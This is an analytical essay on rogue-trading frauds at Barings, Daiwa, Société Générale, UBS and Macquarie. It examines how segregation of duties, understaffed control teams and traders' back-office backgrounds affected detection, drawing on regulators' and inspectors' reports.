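Even so, the judge ended Deloitte's liability at April 1994, because by then Barings' own managers should have investigated and caught Leeson.

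### Daiwa's New York branch

Later in 1995 the Japanese bank Daiwa disclosed that its New York branch had lost over $1 billion through illegal trading by one employee, Toshihide Iguchi. The branch had not adequately separated trading from electronic transfers of funds, and Iguchi was able to trade and hide his losses for 11 years (Minkow, Kastantin and Rick, 2013, *Front Office Trading*). Leeson hid his for less than three, perhaps partly because he had to find cash for his futures losses every day, which a trader in securities does not. The Federal Reserve had noticed some of the branch's weaknesses before the disclosure, but its chairman said that they had not seemed extraordinary beside those at other US branches of foreign banks. Like the judge's point about small brokers in Singapore, this suggests that weak controls were common. Senior managers at Daiwa also deliberately deceived regulators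 about the losses, which a better division of duties in New York might not have prevented.

### What a small office can do instead

Some offices are too small to give each of the four functions to a different person. These offices need compensating controls, which are substitute checks for a firm that cannot fully separate the duties. However, the Association of Corporate Treasurers warns managers about the argument that a firm is too small to segregate duties, noting that Barings' management reportedly gave its auditors the same answer.

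Most compensating controls for a small trading office use people from elsewhere. Barings' Singapore company was small only when considered apart from its parent bank, whose London office had a treasury, a settlements department and a credit committee. Four compensating controls seem most relevant, and account 88888 is a good test of each.

In **head-office confirmation**, staff at head office, rather than in the local office, ask customers and counterparties to agree the trades and balances. This could have exposed account 88888 very early. The Singapore company's system listed it as an error account, while SIMEX's system listed it as the account of a client of Barings in London. Anyone who asked that client to confirm its positions would have been asking London, which didn't know about them. But the control depends on where head office gets its list of accounts. If London had worked from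 Leeson's reports, it would have confirmed every account except 88888. Similarly, a telephone call to Spear, Leeds & Kellogg would have established whether the firm owed the debt attributed to it.

The exchange can send its record of positions and margin straight to head office, but this helps only if someone is responsible for comparing it with other records. On any ordinary day in the middle of a month, such a statement would have shown a large position in an account that London did not recognise. But London already had much of this information. Leeson had removed account 88888 from the daily trading reports but not from the margin file, which still went to London. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated for Singapore's government, found that details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades had gone daily to Baring Securities, another company in the group, according to *Baring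 Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. After Leeson disappeared, managers found the account within hours, The Independent reported.

The exchange's record was not entirely independent of Leeson either. SIMEX calculated margin partly from a daily report that the Singapore company supplied, and Gleeson describes how Leeson offset the position in 88888 against that of another Barings account to reduce the figure. SIMEX still found a discrepancy, and on January 11, 1995, it wrote to the Singapore company about a margin shortfall of about US$116 million on account 88888. It also complained that nobody there could explain the shortfall when Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and no copy of the letter went to the heads of operations in London. If SIMEX had routinely sent its letters to London, Leeson would have found it much harder to answer them himself.

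**Outside reconciliation.** Someone outside the local office compares the money it asks for with the positions it reports. Of the four controls, this one had the best chance of saving Barings, because it needed only what Leeson was already sending. London could have run his reported positions through SPAN, the exchange's standard method for calculating margin, and seen that he was asking for far more than those positions required. The difference was already in the bank's books. According to Gleeson and Eisenhammer, Barings could not reconcile £22 million at the end of 1993, when the hidden losses were about £23 million. The two figures need not match, since Leeson had other sources of cash, but a clerk who insisted on an explanation for the £22 million would have been looking for roughly the right amount more than a year before the collapse. By February 24, 1995, the unreconciled amount had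 reached £306 million.

Staff at Barings' London office explained the extra money as support for positions held by the group's Japanese securities company, but nobody tested this explanation. Other parts of the group and outside banks were in fact funding those positions.

A limit on payment authority usually caps what a local employee can pay out alone, which would have done little to stop Leeson at Barings. He was paying an exchange what Barings owed it, so any honest second signatory could have checked the demand and signed. A limit on the money London sent to Singapore would have been more effective. If London had refused to advance more than £100 million beyond what it could match to known positions, the transfers would have stopped by the end of 1994, when the unreconciled amount was £120 million, and Leeson would soon have missed a margin call. This limit would not have worked in 1992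 or 1993, when he could still pay with customers' margin.

Someone can enforce a funding limit without understanding the trades, and few people in London understood Leeson's. But that person must be willing to refuse money to the office that seems to be earning half the profits. Barings' managers believed they were financing a nearly riskless business, so they might well have raised a £100 million limit if Leeson had reached it.

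## How does understaffing weaken a separation that exists on paper?

Nobody in Singapore could check Nick Leeson's trades independently because the staff who were supposed to check them worked for him. Three other banks had operations and finance staff who did not report to the traders, but still lost money to traders who invented trades. The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on Jérôme Kerviel's positions, which it discovered in January 2008. The Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion on Kweku Adoboli's positions in 2011, and the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, lost about $57.8 million on Travis Klein's in 2022. The operations and finance staff noticed many of the false entries, but they usually asked the trader for an explanation and usually accepted it.

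### A desk that outgrew its checkers

Kerviel worked on a desk that sold "turbo warrants", contracts that let the bank's clients bet on shares or an index. He was supposed to offset the risk of each sale, often with index futures, and the whole desk's net position was not meant to exceed €125 million. In the first 18 days of January 2008 he bought futures worth €49 billion and hid them behind fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, describes what went wrong.

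The inspectors found that transaction volumes had doubled in twelve months, that the front office had grown from 4 people to 23 in two years, and that the range of exchange-traded funds had grown from 12 to 80. But the middle office lost many of its staff and was "chronically under-staffed" in 2007. The inspectors gave figures for the growth in trading but not for the shortage of checkers, so the number of trades each checker had to handle is unknown.

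The accounting firm PwC (2008), which advised a committee of the bank's independent directors, agreed that the control departments' resources had not kept up with the front office. It added that the middle and back offices lacked senior people, and that manual processing and heavy workloads had stopped some existing controls from working properly. But PwC started from the inspectors' findings and did not investigate the fraud itself, so its agreement is not strong independent evidence.

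Kerviel's direct manager in the front office resigned in January 2007, and for two and a half months nobody replaced him or supervised Kerviel day to day. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without any real control over the desk. In March, Kerviel validated the results of his own main account. His hidden position in futures on the DAX, the main German share index, grew from about €850 million on January 24 to €2.6 billion at the end of February and €5.6 billion at the end of March. His hidden positions in 2006 had peaked at around €140 million.

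Kerviel had been hiding positions since 2005, under the manager who left, so the vacancy alone does not explain this growth. A new manager arrived in April but provided little supervision, and by July the position exceeded €30 billion. He had no experience of running a trading desk. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but the fictitious trades made it appear to do so. He did not regularly consult the list of the day's trades or the system that explained where profits came from, and the inspectors thought that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

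The Irish Times' *Kerviel in court over Socgen trading case* reports Kerviel's claim that his superiors must have known what he was doing. The inspectors concluded that they had not known. The bank had an interest in that conclusion, and later argued in its statement *Kerviel case* that his crimes "bear no comparison" with the shortcomings in its controls. The inspectors' admissions about staffing and supervision are easier to trust because they embarrassed the bank.

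UBS also left a gap in supervision. In April 2011 it moved Adoboli's desk to a new division, where his new supervisor was in the United States rather than near the desk in London. The supporting staff and systems were to follow in stages, and the move was still incomplete when UBS discovered the losses in September. The FSA, then the British regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. According to its *Final Notice* (2012), the report on cancelled, amended and late trades in exchange-traded funds kept going to the old supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk.

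### How a queue changes the check

A shortage of staff can undermine an independent check without anybody deciding to abandon it. Suppose a middle-office team has four people who can each spend six hours a day investigating breaks, or 1,440 minutes in total. Comparing a break with outside evidence, such as by finding the exchange's record or phoning the counterparty, takes 30 minutes. Asking the trader and writing down the answer takes five minutes. If 40 breaks arrive each day, the team can compare all of them with outside evidence in 1,200 minutes.

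Then trading and the number of breaks both double, and one of the four resigns. The remaining three have 1,080 minutes for 80 breaks. If they must clear every break by the evening, they can compare only 27 with outside evidence and have to take the trader's word for the other 53. The share they check properly falls from 100% to 34%. If trading doubles again and nobody joins the team, they can properly check only 11 of 160 breaks, or 7%.

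If the team refused to hurry, it would finish 36 of the 80 breaks each day and leave 44, which would add up to a backlog of 880 after four working weeks. Any manager can see that backlog and will probably complain about it, but would find it much harder to see that 53 of the day's explanations came from the trader and that nobody tested them. A sensible employee who wants to avoid complaints will therefore clear the queue rather than test every explanation.

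Staff then usually correct or cancel an entry so that the two records agree. If the trader's explanation was false, both records now contain the trader's version of events, even though separate departments keep the records. An auditor who compares the two a month later will find no difference and may take this as a sign that the controls are working.

A growing desk also makes more honest mistakes, which makes breaks caused by fraud harder to recognise. If 999 breaks in 1,000 are honest mistakes, a checker who believes every explanation will almost always be right and will have little reason to become suspicious. At Société Générale, the staff who monitored market risk attributed anomalies in Kerviel's accounts to recurring problems with recording trades. At UBS, the FSA found that junior operations staff seemed to expect many breaks from Adoboli's desk, and so did not investigate them further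 or report them to managers.

Whether a team has too few people depends partly on what its manager thinks the job is. Comparing 80 breaks a day with outside evidence would take 2,400 minutes, the work of nearly seven people in the example. Clearing the same 80 on the trader's word would take 400 minutes, the work of little more than one person. A manager who only counts cleared breaks could decide that the overworked team of three is too large. PwC found a similar confusion at Société Générale, where staff concentrated on processing trades correctly and treated resolving a discrepancy as if that tested the explanation for it.

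### The trading assistant

Kerviel's trading assistant reported to managers in the operations division, not to anyone in trading. Other departments generally took their questions about Kerviel's trades to the assistant first.

According to Société Générale's inspectors, the assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's fictitious trades. He also entered seven provisions, or adjustments to the value that the computer system calculates, of more than €50 million each. Provisions on this desk were usually no more than a few hundred thousand euros. One provision, in January 2008, was for about €1.5 billion. It hid Kerviel's 2007 profits, which would have revealed the size of his bets.

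The inspectors suspected the assistant of colluding with Kerviel. In an email of December 31, 2007, the assistant had sent Kerviel a valuation of €1,464,129,513, which was close to the inspectors' own estimate of Kerviel's hidden profit. They believed nobody could have arrived at that figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. They could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and they left it to the courts to decide whether he had been an accomplice.

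No court found that the assistant was Kerviel's accomplice, and it would be wrong to describe him as one, although the email remains hard to explain. On August 31, 2009, an investigating judge sent Kerviel alone to trial. The assistant was cleared of charges the same day, according to the bank's lawyer, Jean Veil, in a news report reproduced as Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged 7b fraud* (2009). Kerviel was the only defendant in both the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris' *Jugement* (2010), which sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel* (2012).

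If the assistant was honest, the case is in some ways more worrying. In Jean Tirole's model of collusion, the worker must offer the supervisor something in return for silence. Here, an employee of an independent department may have entered many fictitious trades simply because his job was to enter Kerviel's trades. When the middle office asked him in July 2007 about a discrepancy between the trading results and the accounts, he asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. The answer probably looked more reliable to the colleague who had raised the question because it came from someone in operations rather than from the trader.

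A trader's dedicated assistant saves time because he gets to know the trader's business and can answer routine questions quickly. But the assistant is also the first checker, and he spends all day helping the trader he is supposed to check. A bank that uses such assistants needs someone else to compare the trades with outside evidence, and the assistant's answers don't count as that evidence.

### What happened to 74 alerts

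The inspectors searched the bank's emails for occasions when a control department had found an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They identified 74 such alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other 10.

| Check | Alerts | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Blamed recording problems, notified Kerviel and his managers, and waited for the figures to return to normal |
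| Entry of trades and comparison of front-office with back-office records | 16 | Accepted his explanations without testing them or telling a superior |
| Monthly comparison of trading results with the accounts | 13 | Accepted his corrections, even implausible ones; managers who heard of the problems did not react |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | Checked only that the bank's management data explained the balances |
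| Reconciliation between companies in the group | 5 | Asked operations, which blamed an error in the counterparty |
| Other checks | 8 | Mostly stopped once somebody had corrected the discrepancy; one alert exposed the fraud |

Some of these anomalies were obvious. In May 2007 operations staff found a trade that was due to mature on a Saturday. In June the accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of a wholly owned subsidiary. In July somebody noticed a €7 billion trade with a placeholder instead of a real counterparty. One alert came from Kerviel himself, who asked why he was paying so much in brokerage commission. Operations staff were also surprised by the amount, but they only checked that it matched the invoices, as instructed.

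The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedures that could have revealed the fraud. Most of the checkers followed their procedures, which did not require them to verify what Kerviel said and often did not require them to report even large anomalies to a superior. A fully staffed middle office following the same procedures might have asked the same questions and stopped at the same point. But the inspectors also criticised staff for not going beyond the procedures, and people with a backlog seldom do more checks than they have to.

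In the last two weeks of the fraud, two teams questioned Kerviel about the same eight fictitious trades, which makes it possible to compare the teams unusually directly. On January 7, 2008, the risk department's daily report showed a huge exposure to a small German broker. A support team within the trading division, which investigated such breaches, asked Kerviel to explain. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". The employee who received this answer later admitted to not understanding it. The next day, a colleague took over and asked Kerviel to correct the problem, so he cancelled the trades. The exposure disappeared from the report, and both departments considered the problem solved.

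Meanwhile, accountants were calculating how much capital the bank needed to hold, using data extracted on January 8, a day before Kerviel cancelled the trades. The eight trades had a total face value of €80 billion and would have required €2.4 billion of capital, according to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris. The accountants also asked Kerviel for an explanation and failed to understand it, but they went to their managers, called a meeting and asked for a signed contract or other formal document. On January 18 an employee they had alerted in the trading division went to see Kerviel. Soon afterwards a manager contacted the large bank that Kerviel now named as his real counterparty and learned that it had never made the trades.

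The accountants were busy too. One of them passed the matter to his manager because he had too much other work, and this escalated it effectively. Kerviel could not end their inquiry by cancelling the trades, because they had to explain a figure as of December 31, which remained after he changed the current records. The support team, by contrast, had nothing left to resolve once the discrepancy disappeared. The accountants were partly lucky, since they might have seen nothing if their data had been a few days newer. Still, the case suggests that a busy team can find a fraud if its task requires evidence and does not end when the trader makes the discrepancy disappear.

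### Junior staff, and staff who saw their job as helping

The FSA criticised how operations staff at UBS understood their job, but did not say there were too few of them. UBS treated operations as a "facilitation division", whose staff helped traders clear breaks using the traders' own explanations. The information operations gave managers mostly covered efficiency and the tidiness of the records, and was not designed to show that one trader kept causing problems. Operations could also flag suspicious items for a supervisor in a monitoring system that produced many alerts, but seems never to have done so.

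The problem may have been worse because some middle-office employees hoped to become traders. The FSA thought this might have led them to behave in ways that suited the front office. This is only a possibility, because the independent investigation the FSA relied on did not cover individual employees.

From mid-July 2011, the daily reconciliation at UBS showed a futures trade that Adoboli had booked against another part of the bank, although no other part had recorded its side. A junior operations employee accepted his explanation for the discrepancy. Adoboli reversed the trade in August, and operations cleared the discrepancy. Because operations had cleared it, nobody reported it to product control, so accepting his explanation disabled that check as well as the reconciliation.

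Product control had its own weakness, the profit-and-loss suspension, a temporary adjustment that leaves an amount out of the reported result while somebody corrects an error or waits for a late booking or price. Suppose the system shows the €100,000 loss on the 100 futures, but the trader tells product control that he sold the contracts at 5,000 and has not yet booked the sale. Product control suspends the loss until the booking arrives. The suspension makes the report more accurate if the sale is real, but if the trader invented the sale, it hides his loss without his having to enter a fictitious trade.

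In August 2011 Adoboli asked for suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 30 times the $52 million in net revenue that the desk had recorded for the whole second quarter. A junior product controller did not challenge them adequately or raise them with a superior. Until August 18, the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, which made them harder for anyone else to notice.

A more senior product controller might well have refused, but seniority did not help with another break at UBS, a difference of 209 million Swiss francs in the balance sheet checks for July. Staff reported it to senior people in the trading division on August 19 and formally asked Adoboli for an explanation on August 24. An operational risk committee discussed it and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break on August 31, and UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later. The committee had the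 rank to demand outside evidence, and one confirmation from a real counterparty would have been enough to test what he said.

Klein found a way to choose who checked him. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Macquarie, he approached junior product controllers individually, gave them his own estimate of the day's profit and asked for a breakdown of theirs. If the figures differed, he offered a brief explanation or asked them to leave an amount out for a day while he made a correction. Adoboli had obtained much the same favour. After Klein and the product controllers had agreed on a figure, they sometimes arranged for a "clean" email to go to the rest of the team, who would have seen little sign that there had been anything to discuss.

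Product control had also told Klein that it had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect on profit exceeded $50,000. Such a threshold saves a busy team from chasing trivial differences, but it is much less useful once the trader knows it. Klein invented offsetting trades so that large changes produced a net figure below the limit.

A checker may accept a trader's poor explanation out of inexperience or deference, and the two are easy to confuse because the result is the same. An inexperienced checker may not know that the explanation is poor, and needs training and a supervisor to consult. A deferential checker may see the problem but think that arguing with the trader is not worthwhile. Hiring more checkers of either kind would shorten the queue without making the answers more reliable.

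### Instructions that stop a check too early

Klein recorded 426 fictitious trades at Macquarie between June 2020 and February 2022. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* describes him as "a relatively junior trader" who got past three key controls for 20 months. Macquarie's staff compared the trades in its own system with those on the exchange every day, which should have exposed the fictitious ones. But the comparison left out any trade with a future clearing date, and Klein kept moving the dates forward, so his trades were never checked.

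The changed dates alone should have attracted attention. Macquarie monitored cancelled, amended and backdated trades, and Klein was responsible for 9,269 of the 13,311 on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, or 70%. He averaged more than 20 per working day. Supervisors received a weekly spreadsheet with thousands of lines and relied on the summary at the top, because nobody could reasonably read the rest. Until May 2021, both the summary and the spreadsheet omitted futures cleared through an exchange. After that, the spreadsheet included them, but the system automatically marked them as explained, on the grounds that the daily comparison with the exchange already covered them.

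Both controls therefore missed the trades, the second because its designers trusted the first. A count of amended trades by trader would have helped, and a computer could have produced one every week at almost no cost. Having more supervisors read the same summary would not have helped.

Some of the failures at Macquarie came from poor follow-up rather than poor design. In July 2020, a month after the fraud began, operations staff noticed that several of Klein's trades had no match at the exchange for days at a time. They discussed this with a supervisor and others in the trading division, but nobody followed it through. In November 2021 at least one operations employee knew that Klein was giving trades future clearing dates. The fraud lasted another three months, until a routine risk report showed that he had exceeded a limit. He confessed at a meeting the next day.

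Société Générale had even better evidence in its margin payments but did not use it. Kerviel's futures were real, so the clearing broker demanded collateral for them. From April 2007, his main account made up an average of a quarter of the initial margin that the equity derivatives division owed the broker's Frankfurt office, and in early November it reached 60%. The broker sent a daily statement showing the amount for each account. Operations staff paid the total and checked it against the bank's own calculation, but nobody had told them to look at the individual accounts, and they did not know that one of the accounts belonged entirely to Kerviel's part of the business.

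### Repairs need staff too

Macquarie knew about many of its weaknesses before Klein recorded his first fictitious trade. Two external reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticised its controls against unauthorised trading, and its internal auditors raised related problems in February 2020. The bank set up Project Papa to address the recommendations, but the FCA found that the project had few dedicated staff, too narrow a range of skills and no clear overall plan. A committee overseeing the monitoring of amended trades was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet regularly.

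The clearest link between resources and losses in the Macquarie case is the shortage of staff in the team repairing the controls, though the people who operated them every day were not necessarily short-staffed. The FCA believed that the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had made the planned improvements. It doubled the fine, before a discount for early settlement, partly because a small penalty might have led other firms to think that resourcing such repairs properly was unimportant.

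After Kerviel's losses became public, UBS reviewed its own exposure to a rogue trader and found in 2008 that its support and control staff did not challenge people enough. In December 2010 a second review concluded that "communication and training" had dealt with this. Nine months later UBS discovered Adoboli's losses. A bank can easily count training sessions, but the count reveals little about what a junior employee will do when a profitable trader wants a break cleared quickly. A bank could learn more by sampling cleared breaks and checking what outside evidence supported each one.

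After its loss in the largest trading fraud in its history, Société Générale added controls, including a check that trades with a delayed start date were genuine. Kerviel had used such trades because the bank did not confirm them until a few days before they took effect. When PwC examined the new check in April 2008, three months after the fraud, staff in the bond, currency and commodity division could not carry it out, in part because they already had a large backlog of unreconciled trades of this type. Some of the other new checks produced lists full of routine transactions, which staff then had to read.

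## Does it matter that some traders come from the back office?

Nick Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli all worked in operations before they traded. The records of the Société Générale case provide some evidence that Kerviel's old jobs helped him hide his positions, but much less evidence that people from operations are more likely to commit fraud.

### Three careers

Leeson settled trades for Barings in London before the bank sent him to Singapore in 1992. Adoboli joined UBS in London as a graduate trainee in 2003 and spent about two years in the back office before he moved to a trading desk.

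According to the Paris Tribunal de grande instance (2010), Société Générale hired Kerviel on August 1, 2000, and put him in the middle-office team that kept reference data for its equity derivatives division. He then became a trading assistant, and in January 2005 a trader in the same division. The Irish Times' *SocGen trader's location unknown* said he spent three years in the back and middle offices, while the bank said five. The bank probably counted his time as a trading assistant, since it treated assistants as part of the middle office.

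Both jobs look relevant in hindsight. The reference-data team set up futures and options in the bank's systems. By the time of the fraud, at least, it also managed the "buffer", a database of trades that could not yet pass to the back office. Trading assistants produced each trader's daily profit figure and entered provisions, the adjustments that correct a valuation. Kerviel later used the buffer to hide trades and provisions to hide profits.

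Three days after announcing the loss, Société Générale said in its *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) that Kerviel's middle-office years had given him a very good understanding of all its processing and control procedures. That may be true, but the bank had a motive for stressing it, because losing to an expert is less embarrassing than having weak controls. The bank also accused Kerviel in the note of misappropriating colleagues' access codes, but its own inspectors found no case of his using someone's identity without that person's knowledge. The entries he made are better evidence of what he knew than the bank's account.

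### What the traders needed to know

A fictitious trade is useful only if it stays in the firm's systems long enough to offset the real position in the risk report and disappears before anyone asks an outside party about it. So the trader needs to know roughly when each check happens.

Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that hid Kerviel's positions and the unrealised gains or losses on them, and 115 pairs of trades that hid profits he had already made. On March 1, 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The pair left no position but produced a false loss of €22.7 million to offset a real gain. He also entered at least nine false provisions for the same purpose.

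The table lists the main techniques used at the two banks. The last column is a judgement about whether an observant trader could have learned them without working in operations.

| Technique | What the trader had to know | Could he learn it on the desk? |
|---|---|---|
| Kerviel: trades starting about a month later | Operations confirmed them only in the last five days before the start date | Yes, since this was normal market practice |
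| Kerviel: trades with a subsidiary of the bank | Nobody confirmed them, and accountants compared the two companies' books only once a month | Partly |
| Kerviel: trades with a placeholder as counterparty | They counted in the front office's risk figures but did not reach the back office's records | Partly; operations knew better how long they could stay there |
| Kerviel: pairs of trades at false prices | Which trades escaped confirmation, and in a few cases that nobody checked the price | Partly |
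| Kerviel: provisions | Accountants reviewed them only at month-end | Yes, but a trading assistant would certainly know |
| Adoboli: one-sided internal futures trades | The risk system accepted "internal" as a counterparty and did not require a matching trade | Yes, by using the system |
| Adoboli: real futures trades booked late | The settlement and risk systems took separate entries | Yes |
| Adoboli: false trades in exchange-traded funds with deferred settlement or altered prices | No filter caught odd prices or very large trades, and a price changed in one system stayed the same in another | Partly |

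Kerviel timed his false entries around the bank's month-end checks. The inspectors' list of provisions includes one of €74.5 million entered on July 31, 2007, and cancelled on August 1. Accountants were supposed to review provisions at the end of the month, but the Tribunal de grande instance notes that the bank skipped these checks in January and July. Kerviel also recorded false loans in July to cover the cash missing after a loss of about €2 billion, and cancelled them at the end of August, when the checks resumed.

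He might have learned this in the middle office, but he could equally have noticed it as a trader, because the accounting team had been asking him about discrepancies after other month-ends that year.

Much of the concealment was cruder. In 358 of the 947 fictitious trades, or 38%, the counterparty was "NULL", which the software filled in when someone left the box empty. The inspectors thought a few of these, but not most, might be honest booking errors. Another 385 had a placeholder such as "pending" as the counterparty. A trader needs some knowledge of operations, but less than five years' experience, to predict what will happen to such a trade.

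Kerviel's knowledge of the checks was also far from complete, since he set off dozens of alerts. He got past those by lying, which did not require knowing when the checks took place. To explain discrepancies in March 2007, he gave staff a Finnish-language description of some warrants, which they did not have time to verify. His background may have made the lies more convincing. That summer he persuaded the back office not to make a collateral payment on a fictitious trade by promising to "remodel" it that day as an exchange-listed trade. He never did, but he had described the problem as a colleague in operations might have.

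Kerviel's final mistake came from a gap in his knowledge. He had first booked the eight trades that exposed him against the bank's subsidiary, and in December 2007 the accountants were about to compare the two companies' books. To avoid the comparison, he changed the counterparty to Baader, a small German broker. Baader had no collateral agreement with the bank, so nobody would expect margin payments. But without such an agreement, the bank had to count the trades at their maximum risk when it calculated its capital, and the accountants noticed the result. According to The Irish Times, the bank said that he had never worked directly in risk.

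Adoboli's methods depended less on timing. According to the FSA's account of the UBS case, the bank's systems accepted one side of a trade without the other and did not pass price changes to each other. Anyone who entered trades all day could have discovered this by accident. Operations still found some of the one-sided trades through its reconciliations. When his supervisor asked about these on August 19, 2011, Adoboli said he had been too busy to book the correct trades and had used internal futures instead. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but did not investigate properly.

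Leeson knew when to bring account 88888 close to zero, but he relied far more on his power over the staff who kept the books.

### Loyalties between the offices

A trader who once worked in the middle office keeps his friends there as well as his knowledge. Claire Dumas, the deputy head of operations for Kerviel's division, told investigators that Kerviel was sociable with the various control departments and had built up relationships with them. The head of his trading desk, by contrast, found him taciturn and reserved. The bank alleged that Kerviel used his contacts in the control departments to keep his knowledge of its systems up to date. Its inspectors looked into his network of acquaintances and found no collusion apart from their suspicions about his trading assistant, which no court upheld. But even a friend who is not an accomplice can help a rogue trader, for example by mentioning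 that the accountants are starting a new check.

Back-office staff who hope to become traders may be a bigger problem than those who already have, because there are more of them. The FSA noted that some staff at UBS had this hope. A clerk with this hope has a reason to seem helpful for years, even if the clerk never becomes a trader.

Traders can also move into the back office, or take on operations duties while still trading. Kerviel approved his own monthly results in March 2007, when his desk had no manager, and Leeson kept his settlement job. In these cases, the danger is that people check their own work. BaFin addresses this by requiring a transition period when a trader joins a control department, which works well because the trader's old positions eventually settle. Waiting does not help in the same way when a clerk becomes a trader, because the clerk keeps what they learned in the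 back office.

### Three frauds and no base rate

Three famous cases can show how knowledge of operations helps a fraudster, but not how much riskier it is to hire a trader from operations, because that depends on how many traders with this background never hide anything.

Suppose an industry has 10,000 traders and five large frauds are discovered, three of them by people who once worked in operations. If 1,000 of the traders came from operations, their rate of large fraud is 3 in 1,000, which is 13.5 times the rate of 2 in 9,000 for everyone else. If 6,000 came from operations, the same five frauds give rates of 3 in 6,000 and 2 in 4,000, which are equal.

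The CFO's *Trade secrets* described Kerviel as "one of the lucky few" to move up from the middle office. If such promotions were rare at most banks, three famous cases would suggest that this background matters. But a journalist's phrase about one bank is much weaker evidence of how rare they were than a count would be.

A proper study would need the career history of every trader at many firms, including those who left quietly. It would have to count small frauds and near misses as well as disasters, and compare traders who worked on similar desks for similar periods. The type of desk matters because fictitious trades are easier to hide where large purchases and sales normally offset each other, as they did in the products Kerviel and Adoboli traded. If banks often promote operations staff to such desks, the type of desk could explain some of the apparent danger of a back-office background.

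Counting only disasters can also make former operations staff look more dishonest than they are. Suppose they are no more dishonest than other traders but can hide a loss for three years instead of three months. Their losses would have longer to grow, so they would appear in the newspapers more often. That would be a good reason to watch them more closely, but it would not make them worse people to hire. The bias can also run the other way, because the most skilful concealers may trade their way out of a loss and never be counted.

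Traders without this background have also hidden losses. John Rusnak, who cost the American bank Allfirst $691 million with the help of invented currency options, had traded currencies at other banks before he joined it. Product control told Travis Klein of Macquarie about its $50,000 threshold, so he did not need a middle-office job to learn it.

People who defend these promotions also argue that a trader who understands operations makes fewer mistakes. Someone who has spent a week tracing a wrong contract code will probably take more care when entering one. Fewer mistakes mean fewer breaks, which gives the middle office more time to investigate the rest and makes a fictitious trade easier to notice. The argument is plausible, though it rests on common sense rather than measured error rates. The investigation of UBS offers some indirect support, as it found poor cooperation between the front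 and back offices and too little understanding of the trading process from start to finish. Keeping the two groups entirely apart would probably make both problems worse.

### What supervisors advised after Kerviel

FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, addressed the point most directly in *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), guidance it issued three months after the Société Générale loss. Without naming the trader, it noted that in at least one recent case his intimate knowledge of back-office and risk procedures may have let him avoid detection for much longer.

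FINRA advised firms to revoke a new trader's back-office access, limit what staff know about the details of surveillance, and consider changing those details when a back-office employee becomes a trader. It did not ask firms to stop promoting people from the back office. It pointed out that if a firm divides monitoring by type of product, a trader who knows this can spread fictitious trades over several products so that no single person reviews them all. Kerviel similarly varied his techniques to avoid dealing with the same control staff too often.

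The notice describes sound practices for firms to consider, but it is not binding. FINRA still lists it on its website. The listing does not settle the notice's legal status, but the advice is not obsolete.

In Britain, the FSA spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London and published its advice in its newsletter, *Market Watch*, in March 2008. The FSA later said the newsletter covered four topics: front-office culture, trading limits, the willingness of control staff to challenge traders, and risk management. Career moves were not among them. *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reports that a later issue described gaps firms had found in their own controls, including those on compulsory holidays, computer access and cancelled trades. The newsletters never had the force of rules, and the FSA closed in 2013. British firms still have a general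 duty to organise and control their business with reasonable care, which the FSA fined UBS for breaching.

In December 2009 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) proposed that banks closely monitor staff who moved between the front, middle and back offices. CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) records one respondent's objection that "close" monitoring could conflict with labour law, and that nobody had explained how it would work. The complaint about vagueness was fair. The same respondent accepted that such moves might carry some risk, especially within one category of product. CEBS clarified the wording, and its *Guidelines 2010* (2010) dates the final version to October 12, 2010.

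These guidelines appear to still be in force. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS, has stated that its predecessor's guidelines apply unless they are expressly repealed. When a member of the public asked about these guidelines in October 2023, the EBA referred to that statement. National supervisors may comply with the guidelines or explain why they do not, so a bank's obligations depend on its country.

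### Which remedy would have helped?

Banning these promotions would have kept Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli off their desks. It would also have blocked every honest colleague who wanted to make the same move, and it would not have stopped Rusnak. The one real advantage of a ban is that clerks who can never become traders have less reason to please the desk. But it would make operations a dead end for ambitious people, and the middle and back offices at Société Générale were already short of senior staff. Without a base rate, it is hard to justify that much harm.

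A waiting period seems to do little for moves from the back office to trading. Kerviel became a trader in January 2005 and began to build his enormous positions two years later. A year away from the bank's systems would have delayed him, but his knowledge would still have been useful, since the bank continued to confirm deferred trades only at the last moment and review provisions once a month.

Moving the new trader to a different part of the bank is better. Kerviel joined the division whose middle office he had just left, so he knew both its systems and the people who ran its checks. On a bond desk with other software and other checkers, he would have started without that knowledge. This policy also means that clerks cannot expect a job from the desk they check, which weakens the incentive that worried the FSA at UBS. But the bank loses some of the benefit of promoting clerks, because an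 equity derivatives clerk knows less about bonds.

Removing old access is easy to do and to justify, but the trader still knows how the controls work. FINRA's advice to keep surveillance details confidential can help for a while, but a large bank will struggle to keep a timetable secret from traders whom its staff question every month. It is safer to change the timetable. If accountants review provisions only at month-end, a trader can plan around the review. If they also reviewed a few on randomly chosen days, a former assistant would know how the check worked but not when to cancel the entry. The FSA's later newsletter suggested a simpler change, which was to make monthly checks daily.

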